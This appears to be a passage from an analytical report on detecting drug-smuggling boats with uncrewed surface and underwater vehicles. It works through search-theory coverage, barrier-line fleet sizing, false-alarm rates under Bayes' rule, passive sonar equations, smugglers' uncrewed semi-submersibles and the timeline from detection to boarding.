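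The derivation starts by dividing the searcher's path, of length *vt*, into *n* pieces that each sweep an area of *Wvt*/*n*. The target is equally likely to be anywhere in the search area *A*, so the chance that one piece misses it is 1 − *Wvt*/(*nA*). If the pieces lie independently of one another, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − *Wvt*/(*nA*))ⁿ, which approaches exp(−*Wvt*/*A*) as *n* grows. The probability of detection is therefore 1 − exp(−*Wvt*/*A*).

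The ratio *Wvt*/*A* is called coverage. At a coverage of 1, a random searcher has swept an area equal to the whole search area, but has crossed some places twice and others not at all, so the probability of detection is 63 per cent. If the searcher follows evenly spaced parallel tracks, the probability is 100 per cent with an ideal sensor and 79 per cent with the standard model of a human lookout. Planners therefore use the random formula as a floor for what an organised search should achieve. But the U.S. Coast Guard warns that a search pattern designed for a motionless object can cover the wrong water if the object moves.

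Saildrone reports that ten of its Voyagers sailed more than 130,000 nautical miles in the Caribbean over 2,700 mission days in 2023 and 2024, or about 48 nautical miles a day at an average of 2 knots. The company says they covered 12,500 square nautical miles, an estimate it credits to the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Navy. That is roughly 1,250 square nautical miles per vessel.

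A Voyager moving at 2 knots with a sweep width of 6 nautical miles sweeps 288 square nautical miles in a day. In one of those shares, that is a coverage of 0.23, which gives a 21 per cent chance of detecting a smuggling boat that is drifting while it waits for fuel. It would take more than four days for that chance to reach 63 per cent.

A moving boat changes the arithmetic. Against a go-fast doing 25 knots, the speed that matters is the relative speed of the two boats, and nearly all of it belongs to the go-fast. The smugglers in effect do the searching, by running into the sensor's range or past it. Their time in the area is short, however. If they cross a square region of width *B* in a straight line, the speed cancels out and the formula becomes

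*P* = 1 − exp(−*nW*/*B*)

for *n* vessels scattered at random. A square of 12,500 square nautical miles is about 112 wide. Ten Voyagers with a range of 3 nautical miles would detect about 42 per cent of the go-fasts that crossed it, and with a range of 1 nautical mile about 16 per cent.

The company's coverage figure works out to 1,250 square nautical miles per Voyager. A circle of that area has a radius of 20 nautical miles, three times the radar horizon for an open boat in the example above. Ten Voyagers could patrol 12,500 square nautical miles, or follow AIS broadcasts from large ships across that area, but they could not have kept every small boat in it under observation at once.

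### A line across the Windward Passage

Scattering slow vessels over open water wastes much of what they can do. It makes more sense to put them where the smugglers have to pass. Operation Windward Stack took its name from such a place, the Windward Passage between Cuba and Haiti, which is about 80 kilometres (43 nautical miles) wide. If *n* vessels sit in a line across a strait of width *B*, with their sweep widths side by side, the chance of detecting a boat that crosses is simply

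*P* = *p* × *nW*/*B*

until the line spans the strait, after which extra vessels in the same line add little. Here *W* is twice the range, and *p* is the chance that a vessel detects a boat passing within that range.

The vessels gain almost nothing by patrolling back and forth. In barrier-patrol theory, the gain depends on the ratio of the searcher's speed, *v*, to the target's speed, *u*. (Fewell, an Australian defence scientist, contributed a solution for one patrol pattern.) In a wide strait, patrolling multiplies the effective sweep width by roughly √(1 + *v*²/*u*²). A Voyager making 5 knots against a 25-knot boat gains 2 per cent. An aircraft flying at 250 knots multiplies its sweep width by about ten, so it can guard a gap that would take several slow boats, for as long as its fuel lasts.

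If each vessel detects every boat within 3 nautical miles, it covers 6 nautical miles of the passage's width. Covering all 43 nautical miles takes 43/6 = 7.2 vessels, which rounds up to eight. In the previous section's example, availability was 0.70 for a 100-day deployment, so keeping eight vessels on station requires a fleet of 12. If fouling brings vessels home early and availability drops to 0.55, the fleet needs 15.

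If each vessel misses 30 per cent of the boats that pass within range, a single line detects 70 per cent of crossings, however many spare vessels are in port. Adding a second line behind it raises detection to 1 − 0.3² = 91 per cent but doubles the fleet. The table repeats the calculation for the radar horizon and for the one-mile range that Ocean Navigator gives for low-power radar.

| Range against the target (nautical miles) | On station, one line | Fleet at 0.70 | Fleet at 0.55 | Fleet for two lines at 0.70 | Fleet for two lines at 0.55 |
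|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 23 | 30 |
| 1 | 22 | 32 | 40 | 63 | 80 |

Detection range affects fleet size far more than anything else in the table. For the same strait and target, a planner would order six vessels if they took the horizon as the detection range, but 32 if they assumed a mile. The lower availability adds only a quarter to a third to the fleet.

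At an availability of 0.70, seven of the ten Voyagers of 2023 would have been on station. If the Navy had put all seven in the passage, they could have covered 42 of its 43 nautical miles with a sensor range of 3 nautical miles, or about a third of it with a range of 1 nautical mile.

The fleet needed is probably larger than even the two-line estimate. The 91 per cent figure assumes that the two lines miss boats independently, but a rough night would blind both at once. A US surveillance line also cannot run from shore to shore, because Cuba's territorial sea extends 12 nautical miles from its coast. Smugglers who keep close to that coast would pass well outside a 3-mile detection range. They would need to know where the line was, but a vessel with a 6-metre wing that stays in the same place for months is not hard to find.

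### What the tests established

Measuring a Voyager's sweep width against an open boat in several sea states would answer most of the open questions here, but the public record of three tests does not include these measurements.

The oldest trial is the Coast Guard's, held off Oahu in 2020. According to Saildrone (2020), six of its vessels spent 30 days in an area next to Penguin Bank, west of Molokai. These were the smaller Explorers, and the U.S. Coast Guard described the study's primary focus as monitoring illegal fishing. The trial provides some evidence about keeping a small fleet at sea, less about finding go-fast boats, and very little about current sensors.

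Commander Blair Sweigart, who directed the demonstration, said in a U.S. Coast Guard article that the vessels had been "very effective across a variety of mission areas" and had helped the service understand what the technologies could and could not do. The article does not give detection ranges or counts of missed targets or false alarms, so readers cannot use it to check his judgement. The Coast Guard released a short report of preliminary results and planned a full one for mid-2021.

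One participant, boat driver Houston Riley, liked that the service's own autonomous boat could steer a search pattern by itself, which freed the people aboard to keep a lookout. This is useful in a rescue, but it depends on having a crew, so it doesn't apply to a boat left empty for months.

The Key West test of 29 September 2023 was much closer to the drug mission. JIATF South and Saildrone wanted to learn how many vessels a given area would need (*n* in the formulas above) and how to raise the chance of detecting suspected drug runners (*P*). U.S. 4th Fleet announced that the evaluation had succeeded, and Captain David Fowler of 4th Fleet called the test "one small step". The announcement does not give *n*, *P*, the types of target, the distances, the sea state or the standard for success.

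On 14 September, two weeks before the test, Saildrone (2023) announced the deployment of Windward Stack's ten Voyagers from Key West. The test results therefore cannot have determined the size of that first fleet, but they may have influenced the later increase to 20.

The Coast Guard has since tried using uncrewed vessels and aircraft together in the Mona Passage, which covers 3,200 square miles between Puerto Rico and the Dominican Republic. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Innovative Demonstration Proves Effective for U.S. Coast Guard on Maritime Smuggling Routes* (2026) describes the month-long demonstration, called COQUI, in which two of each sent information to Coast Guard and Customs and Border Protection command centres. The organisers recorded significantly less illicit activity in the passage during the demonstration, and Customs and Border Protection credited the technology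 with helping agents make several arrests.

The arrests are good evidence that the information was useful, but the drop in activity is harder to interpret. The strait is roughly 65 nautical miles wide, so two vessels with a range of 3 nautical miles would have covered less than a fifth of it, and the aircraft cannot have been overhead constantly. Smugglers may have stayed at home, moved to another route, or crossed where nobody was looking. The Federal Laboratory Consortium gives no count from before the demonstration or from a neighbouring area, and bad weather could cause the same drop over a single month.

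A better test would be simple. The Navy could hire a local open boat, send it past a Voyager many times at distances that the analysts don't know in advance, by day and night and in different seas, and record each hit and miss. The recordings would also show how often the radar reported a boat that was not there. If JIATF South did this at Key West, it already has the curve needed to calculate a sweep width. It might reasonably keep the exact ranges secret, since smugglers would use them, but it could publish the method and have an independent body check the result.

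### How software sorts the contacts

*The Theory of Search* points out that electronic sensors in rescue work usually only detect an object, and someone often has to go and look to identify it. A Voyager is too slow to do that with most boats, so software has to work out what it can from a distance.

The software first compares radar tracks with AIS, checking whether a ship is broadcasting from about the same position as each track, with about the same course and speed. A match identifies the contact, and an operator can usually put it aside. A contact with no match is called "dark". The comparison can go wrong when an AIS report is a few minutes old, when two boats are close together, or when the radar contact is actually a wave. False radar contacts never have an AIS signal, so they all end up among the dark contacts.

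If the boat is close enough for a camera, the system next classifies the image. A neural network, a program trained on many labelled pictures, draws a box around each object and gives it a label and a score, such as "small boat, 0.82". The operator or manufacturer chooses the score above which the system raises an alert. With a lower threshold, the system catches more of the boats that matter but also raises more false alerts. A buyer can therefore learn little from a single accuracy figure without knowing the threshold used.

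The training pictures matter at least as much. Merchant ships, ferries and harbour craft are easy to photograph and label, and a network trained on them may be very good at telling a tanker from a tug, but identifying smuggling boats is a different task. They are small, low and often unlit, and many are the same models of open boat, with the same outboard engines, that fishing crews use. A camera cannot show whether the cargo under a tarpaulin is cocaine or tuna, so the label "go-fast" at best describes a boat's hull and engines.

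An object's movement can also help identify it. The International Ice Patrol, which warns ships in the North Atlantic of icebergs, uses airborne radar that detects both ships and icebergs. The aircraft flies overlapping sweeps, so it normally detects each object at least twice. Operators calculate the object's course and speed from the two positions, and can then distinguish ships from icebergs without seeing either.

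Ships and icebergs move differently enough to be told apart by their movement, but smugglers and fishermen often move in similar ways. An analyst looking for smugglers might search for high speed at night, a long straight run away from a known departure beach, a meeting in open water or hours spent drifting. But fishing crews also hurry home ahead of bad weather, travel before dawn, meet larger boats to hand over their catch, and drift beside their nets. Programs that look for unusual movement are commonly trained on years of AIS records, which don't include boats without AIS. Such a program can detect a tanker that has strayed from its lane and still be poor at judging what is normal for a Haitian or Colombian fishing crew at night.

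### Why most flagged boats are innocent

Saildrone reports that its ten Voyagers detected 116,000 unique contacts in 2023 and 2024, or 43 per vessel per day. The company does not define "unique", so a fishing boat that leaves the same harbour on 100 mornings could count as one contact or 100. It also does not say how many of the contacts were smugglers, so any calculation has to assume that proportion.

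When smuggling boats are rare, even a good classifier can flag mostly innocent boats. Suppose that 116 of 116,000 contacts, or one in 1,000, were smuggling boats, and that the software flagged 90 per cent of them and 5 per cent of the other contacts. It would correctly flag about 104 smuggling boats and wrongly flag about 5,794 of the 115,884 innocent contacts. Fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged boats would be smugglers.

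This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a flagged boat is a smuggler as

*P*(smuggler | flag) = *sq* / [*sq* + *f*(1 − *q*)]

where *q* is the share of smugglers among the boats examined, *s* the share of smugglers that the software flags, and *f* the share of innocent boats that it flags. When *q* is tiny, the second term in the brackets swamps the first. Raising *s* from 90 per cent to 100 per cent barely changes the answer. Cutting *f* from 5 per cent to 1 per cent raises it to about 8 per cent, so a buyer should ask about false alarms before asking how many smugglers the system catches.

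Over 2,700 mission days, the flags in this example would average about two per vessel per day, or 22 a day from a fleet of ten. About one flag every two and a half days would be correct. A small staff could review 22 images a day, but no navy could send a boat to check every flag.

Intelligence changes the result by changing *q*. If an informant reports that a go-fast will leave a certain stretch of coast tonight, the software has to find one boat among perhaps 20, rather than one among 1,000. With the same classifier, the figures are:

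| Share of smugglers among the boats examined | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 20 | 49% |
| 1 in 5 | 82% |

The sensors and software are the same in every row. This is the best reason to tie uncrewed vessels closely to JIATF South's intelligence, and it suggests that a fleet's success depends as much on its informants as on its radar. A wrong tip does proportionate harm. If the go-fast never left the beach, every flag that night is false, and the operators trust each one more than usual.

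A second look can also help if it brings new evidence. If a second sensor had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, flags from both would raise the probability that a boat is smuggling from 1 in 1,000 to about 24 per cent. Another picture of the same hull from the same angle will probably repeat the first mistake. A patrol aircraft's crew may be able to provide a different kind of evidence, such as a sighting of fuel drums, bales or fishing nets.

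The Coast Guard's boarding records show the results of the whole search process, in which intelligence, aircraft and crews' judgement all help narrow down which boats to stop. *Coast Guard Did NOT Report 21% Of Suspected Trafficking Boats Stopped* (Malashenko, 2025) reproduces a letter from the service to Senator Rand Paul. Between 1 September 2024 and 7 October 2025, Coast Guard vessels interdicted 212 suspected smuggling boats and found no contraband on 41 of them, or 19 per cent. They found none on 14 of 69 boats in the Caribbean and 3 of 14 off Venezuela. Some social media posts reversed the figures and claimed that about four in five boats had been empty.

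The Coast Guard's performance report, cited in PolitiFact's *Is Rand Paul right 25% of Coast Guard searches* (2025), shows that the share of interdictions that disrupted a drug run rose from 59 per cent in fiscal year 2021 to 73 per cent (91 of 125) in 2024. The target was 80 per cent. The service noted that its results depended on the quality and timeliness of the intelligence it received. This is what one would expect from Bayes' rule.

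These rates warrant caution. Jonathan Caulkins, a drug policy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told PolitiFact that it was unclear what counted as a "disruption". The term might cover a crew that threw its cargo overboard before the boarding, or a boat with a known trafficker aboard but no drugs. A 2025 evaluation of the Coast Guard's figures for fiscal years 2021 to 2023 also found that some records lacked seizure results or required documents. Most importantly, the rates count only the boats that the Coast Guard stopped, so they cannot show how often the sensors failed to detect a boat.

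If the illustrative classifier were the only evidence, nearly one in five of the boats examined would have to be smuggling boats to produce a success rate of 81 per cent. The share among all small boats in the Caribbean must be far lower, so the people who choose which boats to stop must be using much more than an unidentified radar contact.

### What this means for fishing crews

Of Saildrone's 116,000 contacts, 98,000 were not broadcasting AIS. The company calls these "dark targets" and says they would otherwise have gone undetected. A small fishing boat without AIS usually isn't breaking any rule, although the phrase suggests concealment.

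A missing AIS signal is also weak evidence of smuggling. About 84 per cent of the innocent contacts in Saildrone's total had no AIS signal, so even if every smuggler also lacked one, its absence would multiply the odds that a boat is smuggling by less than 1.2. A prior chance of 1 in 1,000 would become roughly 1 in 845. It is odd for a large merchant ship to switch off its transmitter, but nearly all open boats operate without one, so an alert that rests mainly on missing AIS does little more than identify a small boat.

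Fishing crews can match the rest of the profile without meaning to. They carry extra fuel for long trips, use powerful outboard engines to reach distant grounds, and go out in the dark. A crew that knows a warship has stopped boats nearby may also speed up or turn away, which counts against it. Visible nets and a catch are the only evidence in the profile that an honest crew could easily supply from a distance.

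The Coast Guard's letter gives some idea of how often such suspicion proves wrong once a boat is stopped. Of the 41 boats without contraband, 24 did not appear to have committed any federal offence. Those 24 were 11 per cent of all the boats stopped, or nearly two a month. The Coast Guard did not say in the letter who was aboard or whether any were fishing, and some may have thrown drugs into the sea. Those who had not were at least boarded and searched, perhaps far from land and with a catch spoiling.

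During the same period, the Coast Guard used non-lethal force 105 times to warn or disable vessels that did not comply, according to the letter as Malashenko reproduces it. The Coast Guard did not say how many of these boats turned out to be empty. It used lethal force against none of the 212, so a wrongly suspected crew could at least show the boarding party its hold, which a crew under an airstrike cannot do.

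Cheap AIS transmitters for small boats would help some crews identify themselves, but rivals could use the signals to find fish, pirates could use them to find boats, and smugglers could buy transmitters too. Learning the local fishing patterns would be less intrusive. Analysts would need to know which harbours boats leave before dawn, where they drift, and when they return. Long-dwell vessels are well suited to collecting this information because they stay in one area long enough to detect the same boats many times. JIATF South and the 4th Fleet would have to keep records of innocent traffic and test each new alert rule against them before anyone acts on its alerts.

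## Underwater vehicles and underwater listening

A low-profile vessel keeps most of its hull under water, and much of the noise from its engine and propeller goes into the water. Fox wrote in *Taking Notes from Narcos* (2020) that such craft "barely peek above the waves" and that most go undetected. Radar and cameras on a small surface boat can detect only the small part above water. A hydrophone, or underwater microphone, can instead pick up the engine noise by day or night, and sound travels much further through seawater than light or radio waves do.

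Published accounts contain little information about how loud these craft are. RUSI's *Uncrewed and Under the Radar*, a commentary from a London defence institute, describes their acoustic signature as significantly reduced but gives no measurements. Padgett's *Narco-subs* quotes Verineia Codrean, whose company makes an underwater vehicle, as saying that some crews switch everything off and have another vessel tow them. The towing vessel still runs its engine, but it sounds like any other working boat. According to RUSI, Colombian authorities seized a fully submersible, battery-powered craft in 2017. An electric motor is much quieter than a diesel, so the propeller becomes the main sound to listen for.

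### Passive sonar, step by step

Passive sonar listens without sending out a pulse of its own. To estimate whether it will detect a boat, engineers add and subtract quantities in decibels (dB), a scale on which every 10 dB means ten times the sound power:

signal excess = source level − transmission loss − (noise level − array gain) − detection threshold

The source level is the boat's loudness, by convention at a distance of 1 metre. Transmission loss is how much the sound weakens on its way to the hydrophone. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, the loss is 20 log₁₀ *r*, where *r* is the distance in metres. The noise level covers all other sound in the same frequency range, such as waves, rain, snapping shrimp and other ships. A row of hydrophones, called an array, can favour sound from one direction over noise from the rest, and the array gain measures that improvement.

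The detection threshold is the margin by which the boat must stand out from the remaining noise before the software reports it. Lowering the threshold causes more false alarms, as it does with a radar tracker. A signal excess of zero conventionally means a 50 per cent chance of detection.

Suppose that a diesel engine produces a hum of 145 dB in a narrow band of frequencies, and that a single hydrophone lies 3 nautical miles (5,556 metres) away. The transmission loss is about 75 dB. With a noise level of 70 dB in that band and a threshold of 5 dB, the signal excess is

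145 − 75 − (70 − 0) − 5 = −5 dB

and the system will probably miss the boat. An array with a gain of 10 dB changes the result to

145 − 75 − (70 − 10) − 5 = +5 dB

which makes detection likely. Setting the signal excess to zero gives the range: 1.7 nautical miles for the single hydrophone and 5.4 for the array. A downpour or a passing freighter that raised the noise by 10 dB would cancel the whole benefit of the array, and so would a smuggler who made the engine 10 dB quieter.

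Real transmission loss rarely follows the simple rule. Sound bends towards water where it travels more slowly. In the Caribbean it often bends downwards, from the warm surface into cooler water, so little of it may reach a hydrophone just below the surface a few miles away. Reflection from the surface also cancels part of the low-frequency noise that a shallow engine sends sideways, but cancels less of the noise it sends downwards. Both effects favour a deep hydrophone over one attached to a boat.

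A single hydrophone can detect a boat's hum but gives no direction, and an array of hydrophones gives a bearing but no distance. Two arrays some distance apart can locate the boat at the point where their bearings cross. A single moving array can estimate the position more slowly, from how the bearing changes as the array moves.

The software then tries to identify the engine from its steady tones. For example, a six-cylinder, four-stroke diesel turning at 1,800 revolutions a minute fires 90 times a second and produces a tone at 90 hertz. A fishing boat with the same engine produces the same tone, so most boats flagged using hydrophones are also innocent. Hydrophones help more in combination with other sensors. A diesel that sounds close by when radar and cameras detect no boat is unusual enough to investigate, although a low wooden fishing boat in a swell could cause the same mismatch.

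### Gliders, propellers and towed arrays

An uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) can carry hydrophones. The slowest type, the buoyancy glider, has no propeller. It pumps oil into and out of an external bladder, which changes its volume and makes it rise or sink, and its wings turn part of that vertical movement into forward movement. The pump runs only briefly in each dive, so the glider uses very little power and is nearly silent most of the time. Other UUVs use a battery-powered propeller, which makes them faster but noisier and shortens their time at sea. A USV can also carry hydrophones on its hull or tow them on a cable, away from its own noise.

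| Typical values | Buoyancy glider | Propeller-driven UUV | Hydrophones on or behind a long-dwell USV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endurance | Weeks to months | Hours to days; weeks for the largest | Months |
| Speed | About 0.5 knots | 3 to 5 knots | Up to about 5 knots |
| Contact with shore | At the surface, every few hours | At the surface, or by sound to a nearby vessel | Nearly continuous, by satellite |
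| Its own noise | Very low between pump strokes | Motor and propeller | Waves on the hull, motor and generator |

A glider cannot always stay where its operators want it. It loses 12 nautical miles a day against a 1-knot current, even when heading straight into it. Larger propeller-driven vehicles avoid this, and the US Navy is funding long-range models. In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit selected Anduril's Dive-XL for a project that requires vehicles to travel more than 1,000 nautical miles without GPS (ExecutiveGov, 2026). Travelling 1,000 nautical miles at 3 knots takes about two weeks.

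The towed array looks like the best match for a low-profile vessel, because these craft are slow. Padgett quotes JIATF South's figure for their typical speed, 11 kilometres an hour, or about 6 knots. A Voyager at 5 knots would fall behind by only 1 nautical mile an hour, compared with 20 behind a go-fast. If it started close to the target, it could keep the vessel within the illustrative array's range for more than five hours, long enough for an aircraft to arrive. But Roberto Uchôa, a Brazilian federal police officer, gives a top speed of 11 miles an hour for the faster craft in *The Subaquatic Frontier of Drug Trafficking* (2025), which would cut the time to little more than an hour. Towing the array would also slow the Voyager down.

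### Out of contact

Seawater absorbs satellite signals, including GPS, within centimetres of the surface. A submerged vehicle can send messages by sound, but an acoustic modem typically reaches only a few kilometres and needs another vessel to receive the messages. At 1,000 bits a second, a short text report takes under a second to send, while a 100-kilobyte picture of a recorded sound takes 13 minutes.

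Most reports therefore wait until the vehicle surfaces. If a glider surfaces every four hours and detects a low-profile vessel just after diving, the vessel can travel 24 nautical miles before anyone ashore knows about it. The glider's operators could program it to surface whenever it detects an engine, but climbing from 500 metres at 15 centimetres a second would still take almost an hour, and the vessel would travel more than 5 nautical miles in that time. The glider's position would also be uncertain by then, because it has had no GPS fix during the dive and can only estimate how far the current has carried it.

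A submerged vehicle has to act without supervision for longer than a surface vessel does, because it usually has no working link to its operators during a dive. A pilot ashore can look at a Voyager's camera image and change its course within minutes. Without a link, a person "on the loop", who watches a system and can stop it, can do neither. The software has to decide by itself whether a sound justifies ending the dive, whether a leak is serious and whether a ship overhead makes it dangerous to come up.

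Operators do most of their supervising before the vehicle dives. They set the depth limits, the boundaries of the area, the longest permitted time between contacts and the faults that should send the vehicle to the surface. Surfacing more often shortens the time out of contact but reduces listening time. If each visit to the surface takes 15 minutes, a glider that dives for four hours at a time loses about 6 per cent of its listening time, while one that dives for an hour at a time loses 20 per cent.

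A bad decision by a vehicle that only listens usually means a missed smuggler or a lost vehicle, but the stakes would be higher if the vehicle carried weapons. ExecutiveGov reports that Raytheon and a partner demonstrated undersea launches from a UUV called HADALUS during a Navy exercise, a step towards one vehicle that could find and attack a target on the same mission. No one could call off such an attack while the vehicle was submerged and out of acoustic range.

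### What navies have shown so far

No navy appears to have publicly credited a UUV with a drug interdiction, though a force might keep such a case quiet to protect its methods. The public record also contains no sustained UUV operation against trafficking and no published results from a trial against a smuggling craft.

UUVs have an operational record in other work. ExecutiveGov's survey of the US Navy's uncrewed missions mentions mine clearance at the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr in 2003 and an April 2026 announcement that underwater drones would help to clear Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. It lists counter-narcotics work only under surface vessels. By itself, this is weak evidence that UUVs are not used for counter-narcotics, because the survey promotes an industry conference and leaves out most partner navies. But it fits the Navy's own account of its best-known success. *Navy’s unmanned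 vessels key to $81 million cocaine seizure in Caribbean* (Williams, 2026) credits a long-dwell surface vessel with detecting and tracking the target in October 2025.

SOUTHCOM has described the reach it wants for its uncrewed systems as "from the seafloor to space", but this is an aim, not evidence that any are working on the seafloor. SOUTHCOM's *Innovating for Today's Challenges* describes plans for the new Autonomous Warfare Command to use uncrewed systems "across domains" but names no underwater vehicle.

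Fixed hydrophones are also still a proposal. Uchôa recommends acoustic networks at the narrow passages that smugglers have to use, and Naval News' *Colombian Navy captures unmanned narco submarine in Caribbean Sea* suggests hydrophones around naval bases and other key sites. Before anyone pays for a network, a navy could measure the source level of a captured smuggling craft. Colombia's navy seized 19 semi-submersibles in 2025, four of them in the Caribbean, a coastguard commander told Caracol Radio's *Como en una película* (2026). A crew could drive one past a hydrophone at several speeds and known distances, and the result would replace the most uncertain number in the equation.

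### The smugglers' own uncrewed craft

In July 2025 the Colombian Navy announced that it had seized a semi-submersible with no one aboard, near Santa Marta on the Caribbean coast. The craft carried GPS, two Starlink antennas and two cameras. Colombia's international research centre on maritime drug trafficking (CMCON) estimated that it could carry 1,500 kilograms of drugs for 500 to 800 nautical miles, enough to reach Central America. It had no drugs aboard when it was seized, and according to The Washington Times (2025), the navy believed that the Gulf Clan, Colombia's largest cartel, was testing it.

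RUSI dates the capture to 2 July, but The Maritime Executive's *Colombian Navy Captures Unmanned Narco-Sub with Starlink Connection* (2025) reports that the navy found the craft in April and announced the discovery in July. The second account is more likely, since the July date coincides with the navy's press release.

The craft was also less like a submarine than headlines suggested. H. I. Sutton, an analyst who specialises in such vessels, told Naval News that it was not truly submersible and ran low in the water with its air inlets and antenna exposed. He thought it would be very difficult to detect, but no more so than a crewed version, so stealth could not explain why it had no crew. CMCON calls it autonomous, while Uchôa describes it as remotely guided. The satellite link would have let a person steer it from anywhere, and software may have held the course between instructions.

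CBS News' *Drone "narco sub," equipped with Starlink antenna, seized for the first time* reports that the navy described the Santa Marta craft as the first such discovery in South American waters. The idea dates back to at least 1988, when a 21-foot uncrewed submarine, apparently built for a boat to tow, turned up off Boca Raton, Florida. In November 2014 the Colombian Navy found an uncrewed craft at an abandoned camp on the Pacific coast, and in June 2022 Spanish authorities found three under construction near Cádiz, meant for the Strait of Gibraltar. RUSI's summary of CMCON's records gives the earlier models a range of no more than 50 kilometres and a capacity of no more than 200 kilograms. The Santa Marta craft was therefore a large advance in size and range, and it was the first that a navy had captured at sea.

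Removing the crew makes room for cargo. According to CMCON, a voyage of several days typically needs a crew of three. At the average weight of 80 kilograms per person used in RUSI's commentary, removing them frees 240 kilograms for cargo worth about $7 million at US wholesale prices. CMCON estimates that the control equipment costs no more than $50,000, a rough figure based on a comparison with Tesla cars.

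According to Sutton, the main drawback of the uncrewed version is that nobody can repair the engine. On a craft of this size, the crewed version would carry 1,260 kilograms and the uncrewed one 1,500. If the crewed version always arrived, the uncrewed one would deliver no more on average once it failed on about one trip in six. A home-built diesel that has to run unattended for days could easily fail more often.

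Later reports describe equipment and warnings, but no confirmed capture of a second craft of this kind. In March 2026 the Colombian Navy found 110 Starlink antennas in contraband on a cargo boat on the Arauca River. Colombia One's *Starlink, the Missing Piece for Colombian Narco-Submarines to Extend Range* reports that naval intelligence believed some were meant for low-profile vessels, but crewed vessels use such antennas too. RUSI's commentary argues that loaded uncrewed craft may already be operating regularly because they are so hard to detect. That is possible, but the lack of captures is equally consistent with smugglers having tried such craft and found them unreliable.

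### A captured boat with no crew

A boat carrying no drugs can still lead to a prosecution if people are aboard. On 17 November 2026, the French navy stopped a semi-submersible in the Atlantic and found no drugs. A prosecutor quoted in CBS News' *Suspected "narco sub" intercepted in Atlantic Ocean but no drugs found* said that two crew members were arrested because of the vessel's location, its lack of a flag and items on board. Five days earlier, a similar craft had sunk with most of its cargo. French forces saved nearly 330 pounds (150 kilograms) of cocaine and arrested four Colombians, who now face charges. If both boats had been uncrewed, the two operations would have yielded only a small quantity of cocaine and no arrests at sea.

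Investigators would also have had nobody to question about where the boat came from or who was waiting for it. Uchôa considers captured crews the richest source of intelligence about a trafficking network. But he also says that traffickers treat crews as disposable. Someone hired for a single voyage may know little beyond a recruiter and a meeting point.

The boat can supply other evidence. A satellite antenna has a serial number and is linked to a paid account, a GPS unit may have stored the boat's route, and the people who fitted them may have left fingerprints. These clues can help identify the builders and the remote operator, who matter more to a network than a hired helmsman. Prosecutors would still have to connect a specific person to a specific voyage, perhaps with records held by a company in another country.

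Uchôa warns of a legal vacuum, because many countries wrote their laws on the assumption that offenders would be on board. The gap is smaller in Colombia, where, he notes, using, building or possessing a semi-submersible is punishable by up to 14 years in prison. Police there can charge people ashore without finding a crew. Uchôa proposes that other states make it a crime to build or possess an uncrewed submersible with long range, a large cargo bay and satellite control unless the owner declares a legitimate purpose.

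All of this depends on recovering the boat intact. Infobae's *Narcosubmarinos sin tripulantes y cargados con explosivos* (2026) relays a warning from a Telegraph investigation, based partly on military intelligence, that traffickers may rig uncrewed craft to explode when someone boards them. The blast would destroy the drugs and any clues to the shipyard. This is a possible future design, and Infobae reports no captured example. The risk would still justify inspecting an empty craft with a remote camera before anyone boarded it, even if the delay gave the boat time to sink.

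## From a contact to a boarding

A Voyager cannot stop the boats it detects. Before a crew can board one, people in several organisations have to act on the Voyager's report, and the boat keeps moving while they do. A go-fast at 25 knots covers a nautical mile in less than two and a half minutes, so they can lose it after even a short delay.

### From the cue to the watch floor

The sequence starts when JIATF South designates a target, perhaps after an informant's tip. Its staff pass on what they know about the boat, its route and its departure time. This information may come too late for a slow vessel to act on. A Voyager needs 12 hours to move 60 nautical miles at 5 knots, so assigning one mostly means choosing one near the expected route and shifting its patrol area by a few miles.

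Once the software starts tracking a contact, the vessel transmits the contact's position, course and speed, with an image if the boat is close enough. Saildrone says in *Saildrone USVs Support Mission to Secure US Southern Border* (Marine Technology News) that this information appears in near real time on a common operating picture, a map display that several headquarters share. Even a short delay matters, because a 25-knot boat travels about 2 nautical miles in five minutes.

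Staff on the 4th Fleet watch floor must then decide whether the contact is the boat that JIATF South described. They may have only a radar track, a missing AIS signal and an image in which the boat is a few pixels wide. A crewed ship can often get better evidence. Roberson (2025) reports in *U.S. Coast Guard, U.S. Navy Seize Nearly 1,300 Pounds of Cocaine* that the destroyer USS Sampson identified a suspect boat in August 2025 by the extra fuel barrels and packages on its deck, and launched a helicopter after receiving authorisation. A Voyager's camera would show such details only at very short range, so the watch floor will often have to request a ship or aircraft before anyone is sure of the identification.

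### Who takes over

Command of the operation also changes at this point. JIATF South passes the information and control of the ships and aircraft to a law enforcement authority, according to *Coast Guard* (2026), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Cutter Midgett returns to Hawaii following 79-day counterdrug patrol* (2025) puts the change at the moment when "interdiction becomes imminent". In the Eastern Pacific, control then moves from Key West to the Coast Guard's Southwest District in Alameda, California. If the headquarters act late, a ship's crew may reach the boat before they have permission to stop it.

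Someone also has to track the boat during the handover. It is safest for the first sensor to hold the contact until the next crew confirms that it has found the same boat, but a Voyager is often too slow to hold a go-fast that long.

The last part of the chase usually involves more than one craft. On 8 May 2026 the cutter Tahoma met three smuggling boats about 90 nautical miles off Cartagena, Colombia, and launched two pursuit boats and an armed helicopter. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Coast Guard Catches Three Cocaine Boats in a Day Off Cartagena* (2026) reports that two of the smuggling boats stopped when told to, and that the helicopter's crew shot out the engines of the third. The people aboard jumped into the sea, and the aircrew dropped life floats for them. The Coast Guard recovered everyone without injury, along with 2.8 tonnes of cocaine.

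### Ninety-one minutes to a go-fast

Suppose that a Voyager moving at 5 knots detects a go-fast heading in the same direction at 25 knots. The detection range is 6.6 nautical miles, the radar horizon from the earlier example. The go-fast crosses the 13.2-nautical-mile diameter of the radar coverage at a relative speed of 20 knots, so contact lasts 13.2/20 hours, or about 40 minutes. With a detection range of 3 nautical miles, contact would last 18 minutes.

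Suppose also that the software takes 5 minutes to confirm the track, the watch floor takes 10 to identify the boat, and headquarters takes another 10 to choose a cutter and send it the position. The cutter is 60 nautical miles away at first contact, directly ahead of the go-fast, and can make 20 knots. When the cutter turns towards the boat at minute 25, the gap is 49.6 nautical miles. The two close at 45 knots and meet 66 minutes later, at minute 91.

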